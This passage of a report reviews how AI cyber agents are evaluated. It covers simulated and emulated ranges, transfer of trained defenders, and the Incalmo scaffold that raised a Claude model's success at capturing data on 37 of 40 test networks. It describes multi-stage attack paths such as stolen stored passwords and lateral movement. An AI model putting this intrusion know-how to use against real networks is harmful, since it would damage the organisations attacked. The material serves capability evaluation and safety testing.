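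The defenders then faced a new attacker, a less efficient version of Meander that sometimes wastes turns on machines it already controls. The simple rule did better against it than against Meander, but five of the six trained defenders did worse. In 100-step runs, the voting defender scored −26.8, down from −19.5 against Meander. The new attacker also tries to retake machines it has lost, a behavior the trained defenders had never seen in training.

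### Moving an attacker between simulators

All of those tests took place inside CybORG. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved attackers from one simulator, CyberWheel, to others without retraining. Simulators have different lists of actions and observations, so the researchers wrote a translation layer that sorts both by attack stage.

An attacker that won 99.1 percent of its episodes in CyberWheel won 47.4 percent in a second simulator, NetSecGame, when it used this translation layer. An attacker moved to NetSecGame without the layer won 13.5 percent, and one that chose its actions at random won 0.2 percent.

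The researchers also trained a neural network to make observations from the two simulators look alike to the attacker. The gap between the two win rates shrank, but only because the attacker's win rate in CyberWheel fell to 60.5 percent. Its win rate in NetSecGame was 45.2 percent. The neural network helped much more in CyberBattleSim, whose observations differ more from CyberWheel's. The attacker won all 20 episodes there with the neural network and none without it.

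Saika and colleagues have only indirect evidence about emulation. They found that transferred attackers chose each type of action in similar proportions to an attacker run directly on emulated machines. But an attacker can use the right mix of actions in the wrong order or on the wrong machines, so this similarity doesn't show that the transferred attackers would succeed.

Janisch and colleagues ran a simulator-trained attacker on virtual machines. They take its success as a sign that their simulator is realistic, but they also list the simulator's simplifications. In the simulator, an exploit always works if the right service is running, and attackers cannot store and reuse passwords. It therefore could not represent the company network's planted path, which depends on stored passwords.

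### Training on emulated networks

The first version of CyGIL trained agents directly on an emulated network, which avoids the transfer from a simulator but is slow. On a nine-machine network, Li and colleagues measured episodes of about 20 to 30 minutes, and training took up to a few days. Moving to another machine could take two minutes, and resetting the network took up to 40 seconds.

Running several copies of the network at once shortens the wait but needs more hardware. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) describes a system that trains defenders on parallel copies of an eight-machine network, isolated from one another.

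A later version of CyGIL uses the emulated network to build a simulator. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, recorded what the attacker observed before and after every action. They then estimated the probability of each result by counting:

P(o′ | o, a) = N(o, a, o′) / N(o, a)

Here N(o, a) is the number of times the agent took action a after observation o, and N(o, a, o′) is how many of those times led to observation o′. If the attacker tried to log in to the administrator's workstation 20 times from the same position and succeeded 17 times, the simulator would give the login a success rate of 0.85, so no designer would have to guess the rate.

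Training in this simulator took about 6 to 26 minutes on average, depending on the learning method, compared with 7 to 20 days on the emulated network. But data from ten days of random actions was not enough to build an adequate simulator, because the attacker rarely reached the later stages. Data from a full training session was enough, but collecting it took as long as training the agent in emulation.

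Li and colleagues alternated between an emulated network and a simulator. They trained an agent on the emulated network for 35.5 hours, built a rough simulator from the records and trained a second agent in it. The second agent then collected data on more promising routes in the emulated network, and this data improved the simulator. The process took about 37 hours, and the final agent followed the best route in all 50 of its test runs on the emulated network.

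This is the clearest success in moving an agent from simulation to emulation, but the data and the test came from the same network. When the agent tried an action the records did not cover, the simulator returned the most common result, which for an attacker was usually no change. An attacker trained this way has little reason to explore routes that the emulated runs missed.

Other projects use emulation to measure what defenders see. According to *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a platform called CSLE collects figures from an emulated network, such as the number of alerts, and uses them to define a simpler game. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to industrial networks, using simulation for training and emulation for measurements and the final test.

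### A transfer test on 37 machines

The Swedish experiment is a harder test because the defenders had trained on varied simulated networks, not on records of attacks on the range. Nyberg and colleagues trained them on 2 million simulated steps, then ran 134 two-hour episodes on the range. Every 30 seconds, the system checked for new alerts, and the defender could shut down a machine, block its traffic to other subnets or wait. The defender lost points for machines the attacker controlled and for machines it had disabled.

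The automated attacker had two versions. The guided version took the fastest route to a payroll machine, and the exploratory version chose its targets more randomly. The table shows average scores when simulated staff were using the network.

| Defender | Exploratory attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −10,875 | −2,883 |
| Fixed rule that responds to every alert | −12,157 | −9,525 |
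| Trained without alert errors | −14,270 | −13,205 |
| Trained with alert errors | −8,597 | −5,812 |
| Human operators | −2,875 | −2,956 |

The defender trained without errors stopped most of the attacks but disabled far too many machines. Against the guided attacker, about 11,800 of the defender's 13,205 penalty points came from its own actions. The other trained defender waited more often. Its training had included false alerts and missed attacks, each at a rate of 1 percent for every type of attack step. The false-alert rate on the range was 3.3 percent with staff present, so even this defender had trained under easier conditions.

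Doing nothing scored better than every program against the guided attacker, partly because disabling machines carried a heavy penalty. The human result comes from only five people, but all of them kept their penalties low by ignoring false alerts.

Removing machines from the network made no significant difference to any defender's score. These defenders identified machines by type and connections instead of by a fixed position, which may explain why they coped better than the CAGE 2 entries. The change was also milder, because none of the machines that could be removed were on the guided attacker's route.

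A British defence programme also moved an agent from a simulator, PrimAITE, to a system of virtual machines and hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that the transfer had some success after a significant engineering effort.

### Which questions each can answer

Simulators make large, controlled comparisons practical. The altered-network tests in *Beyond CAGE* used 500 episodes for each combination of defender, network, attacker and length, for a total of 54,000. Running that many two-hour episodes on the Swedish range would take more than 12 years. Researchers can also change one rule at a time in a simulator, and no real attack code runs, so a mistake cannot damage anyone's machine.

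Emulation can reveal errors that the simulator's designers did not know to look for, such as a defensive command that also blocks alerts.

| Question | Better test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two learning methods does better at the same task? | Simulation | The answer needs many repeated episodes |
| How much does one change to the network or attacker matter? | Simulation | Everything else can stay the same |
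| Do the agent's commands work, and how often do they fail? | Emulation | Real software determines the result |
| Can the agent cope with the alerts that monitoring tools produce? | Emulation | Simulated alerts reflect the designer's assumptions |

Even in an emulated environment, designers decide how some parts behave. The staff and attackers in both *FOE-Dreamer* and the Swedish experiment were automated, so their behavior was only as realistic as the programs that controlled them.

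For agents that learn by trial and error, Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with a simple simulator and checking its observations, actions and rewards against emulated or real systems. Language-model agents need a simulator's speed less because their main training is finished before the test begins.

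## Why do most ranges assume human operators?

Most ranges assume human operators because their designers built them to train people. Exercises were rare, and the organisers could attack the network, answer questions and judge the results themselves. An evaluator who wants to run an AI agent on the same range a hundred times has to automate that work or do without it, and either choice can change the agent's score.

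### One exercise from start to finish

In the Cyber Czech exercise, teams of security staff defend a network against live attackers. Masaryk University in Brno ran it six times between 2015 and 2017, for about 120 learners in total. In *Lessons Learned From Complex Hands-on Defence Exercises in a Cyber Range*, Vykopal, Vizvary and colleagues (2017) describe how they prepared and ran the exercise.

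Preparation takes months. The organisers decide what the learners should practise, write a background story and plan the attacks. They also write "injects", which are tasks and messages sent to the learners during play, and set the points for each attack, service failure and reply. A green team of system administrators configures about 110 machines and other network equipment, and builds in the flaws that the attackers will use. The organisers and attackers test the plan in a day-long workshop, then rehearse the whole exercise with a separate group of learners.

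On the day of the exercise, a red team of security professionals attacks in a fixed order. It surveys the network, breaks into the public servers, moves on to internal machines and finally tries to shut down a critical application. The white team plays the journalists, the police and the coordinator of the emergency response, and gives hints to teams that get stuck. The green team repairs machines that crash for reasons unrelated to the attack.

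Software checks whether the defenders' services are running. The red team enters the penalties for successful attacks by hand, because the points depend on an expert's judgment of how far each attack got. Afterwards, the white team marks the learners' emails, and the red team prepares an account of its attacks for a half-day workshop. For the next group, the organisers set up a fresh copy of the network, and the people play their parts again.

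*Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (Vykopal, Ošlejšek and colleagues, 2017) studied feedback in a similar exercise that the same university held in May 2017. Only 20 of the 40 participants were learners. Each of the five teams started with 100,000 points and lost some whenever a service was down. The "services" column shows the points left after those losses, and the other columns show points added or taken away.

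| Team | Services | Attacks | Replies to injects | Users' requests | Help from green team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91,843 | −8,500 | 9,000 | −1,100 | 0 | 91,243 |
| 5 | 92,230 | −5,000 | 3,600 | −400 | 0 | 90,430 |
| 2 | 81,280 | −10,750 | 6,425 | −4,000 | 0 | 72,955 |
| 4 | 74,518 | −11,000 | 6,650 | 0 | −4,000 | 66,168 |
| 3 | 85,756 | −12,000 | 2,475 | −1,700 | −9,500 | 65,031 |

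Team 5 kept its services running slightly better than Team 1 and lost fewer points to attacks. Team 1 still won, because the organisers gave it 5,400 more points for its replies to injects. This result is sensible if the aim is to train staff who can also write a clear report during a crisis, but it would be a misleading measure of how well a program defends a network.

### Why the manual work made sense

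The organisers wanted to train people, and much of the manual work served that aim. In Cyber Czech, Vykopal and colleagues found that learners, especially novices, were still learning in the workshop after the exercise, when the attackers explained what they had done. The red team also followed its script closely to give every blue team an equal load, which was fairer but less realistic than letting the attackers concentrate on the weakest team.

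Exercises were also too rare to justify full automation. A six-hour exercise run by 20 people takes 120 working hours, which an organisation can manage a few times a year. A hundred runs would take 12,000 hours, excluding preparation. Some exercises need far more people. NÚKIB, the Czech cyber security agency, describes exercises ranging from five teams of four to 25 teams of 10 to 100 people each.

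Human judgement also kept exercises going when something unexpected happened. Vykopal and colleagues considered automating the attacks because the scenario was fixed. But if the blue team had moved a file, an automated routine might look in its usual place and fail, whereas a human attacker could search for it. The team also knew of no traffic generator that could imitate typical internet users and was easy to install on the range.

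Some results that organisers care about are hard to quantify. Pfaller, Skopik and colleagues (2025) give better decisions and better coordination as examples in *Exploring a comprehensive approach to customize cyber exercises*. Organisers often assess these through observers, questionnaires and reports, but Pfaller and colleagues warn that reports written afterwards can reflect personal interests.

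### How far the surveys support "most"

No major survey of ranges counts how many need a human operator, so the evidence that most do is indirect. *Cyber Ranges and Security Testbeds* (Yamin, Katt and Gkioulos, 2019) reviewed 100 papers published from 2002 onwards. It found that programs that do the work of a whole team attracted attention only from 2014. Only 26 of the papers gave details of scoring, which an unattended test needs. But the review also found growing interest in ranges for testing products and methods, so training was not their only purpose.

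Of the 44 ranges in *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds*, 31 percent served academic education and research, the largest share. Military organisations and companies accounted for 24 percent each, mainly for training. The most common arrangement, at 67 percent, was a red team against a blue team. Simulation was the most common technique, at 60 percent. The review describes it as the preferred method for virtual training, where a person works at a keyboard on a modelled network, so its frequent use does not mean that the operators were programs.

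More recently, Garg, Boualouache and colleagues reviewed 107 publications from 2010 to 2025 in *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description, Generation, and Execution*. Although they looked specifically for work that automates exercises or describes them in a formal language, they still call many exercises static and labour-intensive, with expert instructors writing the attacks by hand. Pfaller and colleagues also report that people do most of the work of planning, running and evaluating customised exercises.

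However, Garg and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Steininger and colleagues that found widespread automation of range operations. This is compatible with most ranges assuming human operators, because software can build and reset a network while people still write the story, play the attacker and judge the result. The claim that most ranges assume human operators is therefore a fair description of how exercises run, but a weaker one of how organisers build the networks. It also applies only to published ranges, since many commercial and military ones disclose little.

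Reinforcement-learning simulators have never assumed human operators. Vyas and colleagues call them "autonomous cyber operations gyms" and define them as environments for programs that attack and defend. They were built partly because organisations don't have enough security experts to put one on every network. CybORG, for example, can run one episode after another unattended.

### What scripted attacks automate

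Partial automation began with the most repetitive jobs. Yamin and colleagues name SecGen, which builds the machines for a scenario, and SVED, which automates the red team's work. Building a network could still be slow, and one tool in their review took 42.5 minutes to create three routers, a switch and four PCs. At that speed, rebuilding the network for each of 100 runs would take about 71 hours.

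CyGIL uses Caldera, an attack tool from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. The user chooses known attack techniques, and Caldera runs them on the target machines in a set order or by simple rules. It can also pass information, such as a password it has found, from one step to the next. A red team therefore doesn't have to type the same commands in every exercise, and the attack is much easier to repeat.

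Other systems automate the organisers' work. Pfaller and colleagues describe the exercise as a flow chart. A program then follows the chart, sending each inject at the right moment and recording what happens. The chart can branch, so a team that solves a problem early can receive a different task from a team that is stuck. They used the system in a national exercise with Austrian organisations that respond to computer emergencies. *Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges* (Bianchi, Bassetti and Spognardi, 2023) proposes automating the white team's assessment, using well-known databases and reports from the red and blue teams. A test without people would need another source for those reports.

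According to *SCORPION Cyber Range* (2024), ICSTASY, a range developed with South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, has autonomous red and blue agents and evaluates exercises automatically. Its main purpose is still to train military users, and its displays let instructors follow each session.

A script that repeats an attack doesn't show that a program could have chosen it. For example, a script might follow the planted path through the five-machine company network and succeed in 100 runs out of 100. But it never has to work out that the password matters or choose between the two workstations, because its author made both decisions. Its success shows only that the planted path works, which is useful for checking the range before a test. CyGIL's agents use the same attack tool but have to choose each action themselves, so their results test whether they can find an attack path.

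Scripted attacks are more useful as opponents for a defending agent, because every defender faces the same attack. However, a defender can learn the script instead of learning to defend, and the CAGE 2 entries that trained against each known attacker may have done this.

### How the human assumptions bias an agent's score

An evaluator who tests an agent on a training range is using a design that suited human learners. The table shows how each design choice is likely to affect the measured ability of an attacking agent. The direction of each effect follows from how exercises work, but its size will depend on the range and the agent.

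| Feature of the range | Likely bias | Example on the company network |
|---|---|---|
| Few repetitions | Too low for rare successes, otherwise imprecise | An agent that succeeds in 5 percent of runs fails all three attempts |
| Story clues written for trainees | Too high | A file on the web server hints at which login to try next |
| Briefing and practice time | Too low if only people receive them | Trainees get a map of the network, but the agent has to discover it |
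| Hints from organisers | Too high with hints, too low against people who had them | A referee tells a stuck trainee to look at the stored password |
| Staff who repair machines | Too low if nobody replaces them | The agent crashes the web server and has no other way in |
| Public walkthroughs | Too high | The agent's training text included the planted path |
| Difficulty rated in human hours | Either way | Reading settings takes a trainee hours and the agent minutes |
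| Judging by hand | Either way | One judge gives credit for an unplanned route and another does not |

Repetition matters most when success is rare. If an agent reaches the payroll file in 5 percent of its runs, its chance of succeeding at least once in three runs is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. In 50 runs, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Three failures could therefore lead an evaluator to conclude that the agent lacks an ability it has. An average over three runs is unbiased but very imprecise. An evaluator makes the opposite error by running the agent many times and reporting only the best run as typical.

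Clues make a range easier because the designers put them there for someone to find. In a training exercise, a memo about a forgotten server is probably relevant, while a real company has thousands of memos that are no use to an attacker. Even without a written clue, an agent that recognises a training exercise can infer that a route to the objective exists, so it has good reason to keep searching after an attacker on a real network might have given up.

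Briefings and repairs can bias the comparison against the agent. Cyber Czech's learners received a plan of the network, login details and several hours to learn the machines. An agent that starts with one machine and a single sentence of instructions has a harder task. In the May 2017 exercise, two of the five teams gave up points for help from the green team, which could restore a machine or grant temporary access to it. An agent running overnight without staff cannot get that help, so one damaged machine may end its run.

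Walkthroughs, which are published step-by-step solutions, are a problem mainly for testing language models. An instructor can forbid trainees to use one during an exercise, but a model may already have learned the solution from its training text. Its score would then measure memory as well as skill. Training organisers publish solutions because explaining the attack is part of the lesson. An evaluator can check for memorisation by changing the passwords, machine names and route and then comparing the scores, much as *Beyond CAGE* did with altered networks. A lower score on the changed range would suggest memorisation if the new route is no harder.

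Human hours are a convenient measure of difficulty, but they depend on who did the work. In May 2017, learners in the same exercise rated the statement "I found exercise difficult for me" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (completely agree), and team averages ranged from 3 to 5. Vykopal and colleagues also warn against adjusting the scoring after a rehearsal if the rehearsal teams differ from the real learners in size or expertise.

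Suppose trainees need six hours for the company network and spend four of them reading settings and logs. An agent that can read this text in minutes might complete the task but still fail at another that takes a person six hours of planning. If a step requires a graphical interface, the human time can instead understate the difficulty for an agent. A person may need ten seconds to click a button, while an agent that works only with text commands may be unable to click it.

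Hand judging can also make it unclear when something happened. In the May 2017 exercise, learners commented that some attacks had occurred well before they appeared on the timeline, because the attackers entered them late. Such a delay does little harm to a lesson, but it would spoil a measurement of how quickly a defending agent responded. Automatic scoring avoids the delay, but it can miss a success achieved in a way its designers did not expect.

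### Training ranges sold for testing AI agents

In 2025 and 2026, several range companies began offering their platforms for testing AI agents. Most of what is known about these products comes from the companies.

Hack The Box, a company known for hacking practice, introduced its AI Range in December 2025 and had added an edition for companies' own security teams by October 2026. Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles* reports that a customer connects an agent and assigns it a job role, and the range records how it performs without help. The customer receives a score for the role, a pass or fail for each environment and a view of performance over time. The company says it regularly adds new environments, which could reduce the effect of published solutions if the agents' developers have not seen those environments. It also claims that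 AI laboratories and government customers have tried the platform.

Cloud Range launched its AI Validation Range in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* describes the range as having realistic company networks with licensed security tools, generated traffic and a library of automated attacks. The company says customers can compare agents with human defenders and decide which tasks to give each. If the automated attacks follow fixed scripts, they would show how a defender copes with known attacks but not with an opponent that adapts. A fair comparison would need to give agents and people equal briefings, practice time and help.

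SimSpace, another range company, describes a change from occasional exercises to continuous "AI proving grounds", where customers repeat scenarios and compare versions of an agent. It argues that ranges already provide the realism and isolation these tests need. This is plausible for the network, but much less plausible for the work that exercise staff used to do. CybExer's *Cyber Range Specs* makes the narrower claim that the company's emulated range can validate AI security tools alongside human training.

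These offers show that range companies see a market for testing agents, but they are weak evidence that the tests are accurate. Neither the Hack The Box nor the Cloud Range announcement gives an agent's results, the number of runs behind a score, or a comparison with its performance on a working network. A customer would need this information to tell whether an agent passed because of its ability or because of how the range was adapted.

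## How much do the tools given to an agent change its score?

Tools can raise an agent's score from near zero to near the maximum. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested the language model Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 emulated networks. The model captured a critical machine or data file in 3 of them when it had to write its own commands, and in 37 when it could hand each stage of the attack to specialised software. Newer models need less of this help, but the choice of tools still affects what they can do.

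### Tools made for people

Most security tools are designed for a person watching the screen. A language-model agent usually works through a shell, a program that accepts typed commands, and its scaffold returns the output only when a command has finished.

An agent can stall when a tool opens an interactive session and waits for more input. A person would notice and type a reply, but the scaffold may keep waiting for the command to finish. Meta's *Autonomous Offensive Cyber Operations*, a guide to the company's 2024 test of autonomous attacks, limits each command to five minutes by default. A shorter limit would waste less time but could cut off a slow scan that was working.

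In Meta's test, the model had an attacking machine with standard tools, one target machine with planted weaknesses, and up to 100 turns. Because there was only one target, the test could not measure whether a model could move laterally from one machine to another across a network.

Graphical tools pose a different problem, because an agent that handles only text can't look at a map of the network or click a button. It has to find a command-line tool that does the same job, unless the scaffold can convert what's on the screen into text.

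Long output uses up the model's context, which is the limited amount of text it can consider at once. In one run that Singer and colleagues examined, the agent entered 108 commands and finished with 157,760 characters in its context. One command produced more than 30,000 of those characters, nearly a fifth of the total, and most of them were file paths. A person would skim such a list, but this agent's scaffold kept all of it. Singer and colleagues think long contexts probably make it harder for a model to keep to a plan.

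Human attackers also remember things that no tool records for them. In the five-machine company network, a person who finds the web server's stored password might still remember it an hour later when they reach the workstations. The agent sees the password as one line among thousands and may not connect it with a machine it has just discovered.

### How agents failed with existing tools

Singer and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic, built their 40 networks as a benchmark called MHBench. Each network has 22 to 50 machines. The researchers designed ten by hand, including a copy of the network at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In the 2017 Equifax breach, attackers entered through a publicly known flaw in the web servers, found stored passwords and copied data from 48 databases. A program generated the other 30 networks at random and checked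 that each had a path to every objective. All the flaws were already public, and nobody defended the networks.

Each agent had five attempts per network, each lasting up to 75 minutes. A network counted as a success if the agent obtained at least one critical asset (a key machine or data file) in at least one attempt. This measure is generous, because an agent with a 20 percent chance in each independent attempt would have a 67 percent chance of success on the network. The researchers therefore also counted the successful attempts and the share of all critical assets that the agent obtained across the five attempts.

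The researchers first tried existing systems on the ten hand-designed networks. Caldera and three language-model scaffolds (CAI, PentestGPT and one from CyberSecEval 3, the collection that includes Meta's test) all failed to obtain a critical asset. The best system was a plain shell with a prompt that the researchers wrote with an expert at a leading AI developer. With Sonnet 4, it succeeded on two of the ten.

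In the logs from the two networks where the shell agent did best, between 47 and 90 percent of its tasks were irrelevant to the objective, depending on the model. Between 6 and 41 percent were relevant but carried out incorrectly. The irrelevant tasks are a less clear sign of weakness than the incorrect ones, because the researchers judged relevance against a solution they already had, and an attacker without one has to explore some dead ends.

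The shell agent also had trouble keeping control of machines it had captured. Human attackers usually install a program that stays in contact and accepts further orders, but the agent often repeated its break-in for each new command. As it moved deeper into the network, each command depended on a longer chain of break-ins, any of which could fail.

### What Incalmo does for the model

Incalmo separates planning from execution. The model chooses among five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, or copy data out. It writes its choice as a short piece of Python. A conventional program for each task then selects and runs the detailed commands.

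Three services support the model and these programs. The first stores what the attack has discovered in a database, so the model can look up a fact when it needs one instead of keeping every output in its context. The second uses the machines and flaws found so far to work out possible routes. The third maintains control of captured machines.

On the company network, the model could ask Incalmo to search the web server, and Incalmo would find and record the stored password. If the model then asked to move to the administrator's workstation, Incalmo would use the password to log in. The model would still have to decide where to go, and it could waste time on the clerk's workstation. In a run on the Equifax network, Sonnet 4 first captured a web server that gave it no further access, then tried the other one and found the passwords.

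| Result with Sonnet 4 on 40 networks | Plain shell | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical asset in five attempts | 3 networks | 37 networks |
| Success in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| Every critical asset obtained across the attempts | 0 | 9 |

Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. Attacking the three networks where Incalmo failed required a second scan from inside the network. The model did not seem to take into account that a scan from a different position can find different machines. In some other runs, it stopped after obtaining one asset, although it could have used the route service to find more paths.

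Incalmo's programs provide much of the skill an attacker needs, including a library of working attacks on known flaws, so the gap between 3 and 37 does not show that Sonnet 4 had all of that skill and lacked only a convenient way to use it. In its summary of an earlier version of the study, from June 2025, Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these test networks in mind. With Incalmo, the model's task is closer to the one in CybORG's emulation, where ready-made commands carry out the agent's choices.

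### Tests that removed parts of the layer

To find out which parts mattered, Singer and colleagues ran reduced versions of Incalmo on the ten hand-designed networks with ten different models.

| Version | What the model could use | Networks with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Full Incalmo | Five high-level tasks, discovery database and route service | 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| Without the two services | Five high-level tasks | 1 to 5 fewer |
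| Without the high-level tasks | 19 smaller actions and the two services | 0 for every model |

The high-level tasks made the largest difference. The 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or exploiting a single flaw, mirrored those that Incalmo's own programs use, so the model had similar abilities but had to combine them itself. The version with these actions did worse than Sonnet 4 with a plain shell, which succeeded on two of the ten networks. It may have done worse because the model could use only the 19 actions, while a shell would have let it try others. The test therefore does not isolate the effect of smaller steps.

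In the version without the services, only the model lost access to them. Incalmo's programs could still look up machines and routes, so the result probably understates how much the services contribute.

In another test, language-model agents replaced the conventional programs and had up to ten interactions to complete each task. Claude Sonnet 3.5 acted as both the planner and the agents on three networks. It never succeeded when all five programs were replaced, but it obtained critical assets on all three networks when only the program for moving between machines was replaced. The agents' errors probably added up along the attack chain.

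The choice of model mattered less than might be expected. With the Incalmo layer, the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 copied every database in the Equifax network, while the larger Sonnet 4 with a shell copied a single file. Incalmo can therefore help a great deal on networks that suit it, but this result is little evidence of whether Haiku could attack a network where Incalmo's library had no working attack.

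### Claude models with standard tools

Anthropic later tested its Claude models on nine networks from the same project without Incalmo. The models had only a shell on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common open-source security tools. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, at least one model obtained a critical asset on each of four networks, and no model did on the other five. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model to succeed on a "Dumbbell" network, which has 30 machines, including 15 web servers.

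In January 2026, Anthropic published more detail about the Equifax network, including a comparison of three runs that shows how the division of work between model and tools changed. Sonnet 3.5 with a shell searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and gave up without scanning the target network. The same model with Incalmo copied all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 with a shell recognised the flaw in the web server, wrote a working attack from memory and reached the databases through that server.

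Sonnet 4.5 did this in only two of five attempts, and it is unclear how much data it obtained each time. The company claimed in its main announcement, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, that the model could copy all the simulated personal information. But the published comparison lists "2+ database files" for Sonnet 4.5, and the system card's measure of reliability requires only one critical asset.

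The results show that a newer model could do some of the work that had previously required Incalmo. However, the Equifax flaw had been public since 2017 and is well documented, and a model that knows it from training may do much worse against an obscure flaw. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, captured 67 of 164 flags on eight MHBench networks without defenders. At least one of those networks had only six machines, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier results.

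### Low scores that better scaffolds raised

Elicitation means getting the best performance from a model, and a test that fails to do this is under-elicited. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects examples of under-elicitation from hacking puzzles and small programming tests. On one test of memory errors, the original evaluators reported a success rate of 5 percent. Project Zero, a security research team at Google, raised it to 100 percent with changes to the agent that Petrov and Volkov call straightforward.

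In earlier work with two colleagues, Petrov and Volkov raised the score on InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, from 40 to 92 percent in five weeks. Their 2025 paper lists OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model for both scores, but it cites a 2023 paper for the lower one. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so the lower score probably came from an older model, and part of the gain may come from the change of model rather than the scaffold.

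Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research propose using contests to find better set-ups. In March 2025, they invited AI teams to two hacking competitions for people. In the first, four of the seven agents solved 19 of 20 puzzles. One team had spent about 500 hours developing its scaffold and another only 17. Palisade's own entry, an ordinary coding agent with a prompt for hacking puzzles, did equally well.

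The scaffolds' results differed more clearly in the second competition. About two thirds of its 62 puzzles required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to do.

| Agent | First competition, out of 20 | Second competition, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's coding agent (Claude Code) | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's own design (React&Plan) | 14 | 2 |

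An evaluator who saw only the second set of scores might conclude that the coding agent lacked hacking skill, when it mostly lacked a suitable connection to the targets. The table is weaker evidence of the effect's exact size, because the teams could use different models. Success with puzzles also did not carry over to networks. CAI, which tied for the lead in the first competition, obtained nothing on the ten MHBench networks where Singer and colleagues tried it with Sonnet 4.

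The problem also occurs outside contests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater cyber abilities in some models than pre-release tests had shown.

### What a range score describes

A range score measures a combination of model, scaffold, tools and budget on a particular network. For example, Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of 40 undefended networks when it had a shell, standard tools, an expert's prompt and five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each network. Reporting only that it succeeded on 3 of 40 networks would leave out most of what a reader needs.

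The budget includes time, money, attempts and tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Token budgets also affect scores on the UK AI Security Institute's ranges. The number of attempts alone can change a score. Anthropic reports results on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, for 1, 10 and 30 attempts per problem. With 30 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 solved more than 80 percent of the problems at least once. That figure is relevant only to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed.

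Safeguards are also part of the set-up. Singer and colleagues could not test the o-series or GPT-5 models because OpenAI's public service blocked the attacks. A score of zero in such a case would be weak evidence of what the model could do without the safeguard.

### Standard tools or the strongest set-up

Evaluators can give every model the same tools or look for the set-up in which each model performs best. Standard tools make it easier to compare models and track progress. If Sonnet 4.5 does better than Sonnet 4 with the same shell, prompt and budget, the model is the likely reason. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* argues that a common framework is needed because existing tests differ so much in their methods and measures that their results are hard to compare.

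The same tools do not help every model equally. CAIBench's results suggest that matching the scaffold to the model can change performance by a factor of up to 2.6 in contests where agents both attack and defend. Testing every model with one standard scaffold can therefore favour some of them, and a basic scaffold can understate the abilities of all of them. CAIBench's developers also make the CAI scaffold, so they have an interest in how evaluators choose scaffolds.

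The argument for testing agents with the strongest set-up is that attackers can choose their own tools. Anthropic's system card describes the failures on five networks as a critical gap that significantly reduces the risk of catastrophic harm from Sonnet 4.5. But Incalmo's code is public, and older models using it had at least partly succeeded on nine of the project's original ten networks. Failure with a plain shell is therefore weak evidence that an attacker who added such a layer would also fail. Anthropic's conclusion is more plausible for real networks, where an attacker would first have to extend Incalmo's tools.

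Searching for the strongest set-up is expensive and has no clear end. Singer and colleagues estimate that testing 9 systems with 10 models on all 40 networks, five times each, could cost $270,000 and take 937 days if the trials ran one after another. Even then, the best score would be only a lower bound on what a model can do, since another team might find a better scaffold. The search can also produce tools that fit the test networks too closely, and their scores would overstate the threat to other networks.

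A fixed, simple set-up is better for measuring progress between models. Deciding whether a model is safe to release requires a serious attempt to build the strongest set-up, preferably tested on some networks that the tool builders have never seen. Running both set-ups on the same networks would also show how much of the score depends on the added tools, as the MHBench comparison did for Sonnet 4.

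## How is a range built and scored for an AI agent?

To test an AI agent on a range, an evaluator has to replace the exercise staff with software. Programs set up the network, start the agent, record what it does, check whether it succeeded and restore everything for the next run. The evaluator also has to choose a scoring rule, and that choice can change which of two agents looks stronger.

### Preparing the company network

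An evaluator could prepare the five-machine company network in seven steps:

1. Write an objective that a program can check. "Steal the payroll file" becomes "return the string in the payroll file". A program puts a new random string there before each run, so the agent can't know it from its training text or an earlier run.
2. Describe the network in a configuration file, and have a program build all five machines from it, with their accounts, stored passwords and planted flaws.
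3. Save a snapshot of every machine and restore it after each run. The attacker's own machine needs the same treatment, because notes left there would help the agent next time.
4. Record every command and its output, and everything the model reads and writes. Keep the records on a machine that the agent can't reach.
5. Have a program outside the network compare the agent's string with the correct one. The agent's own claim of success doesn't count.
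6. Limit the steps, tokens and time, and record why each run ended.
7. Repeat the run under the same conditions.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of reset for a test on single-machine puzzles. The reset clears the attacking machine's command history, temporary files and any passwords from the previous run.

Even if all five machines start correctly, the planted path may not work. For example, a wrong network rule could stop the web server from reaching the workstations. Every agent would then score zero, and the evaluator might blame the agents. So someone has to complete the whole path before the test, or have a program do it.

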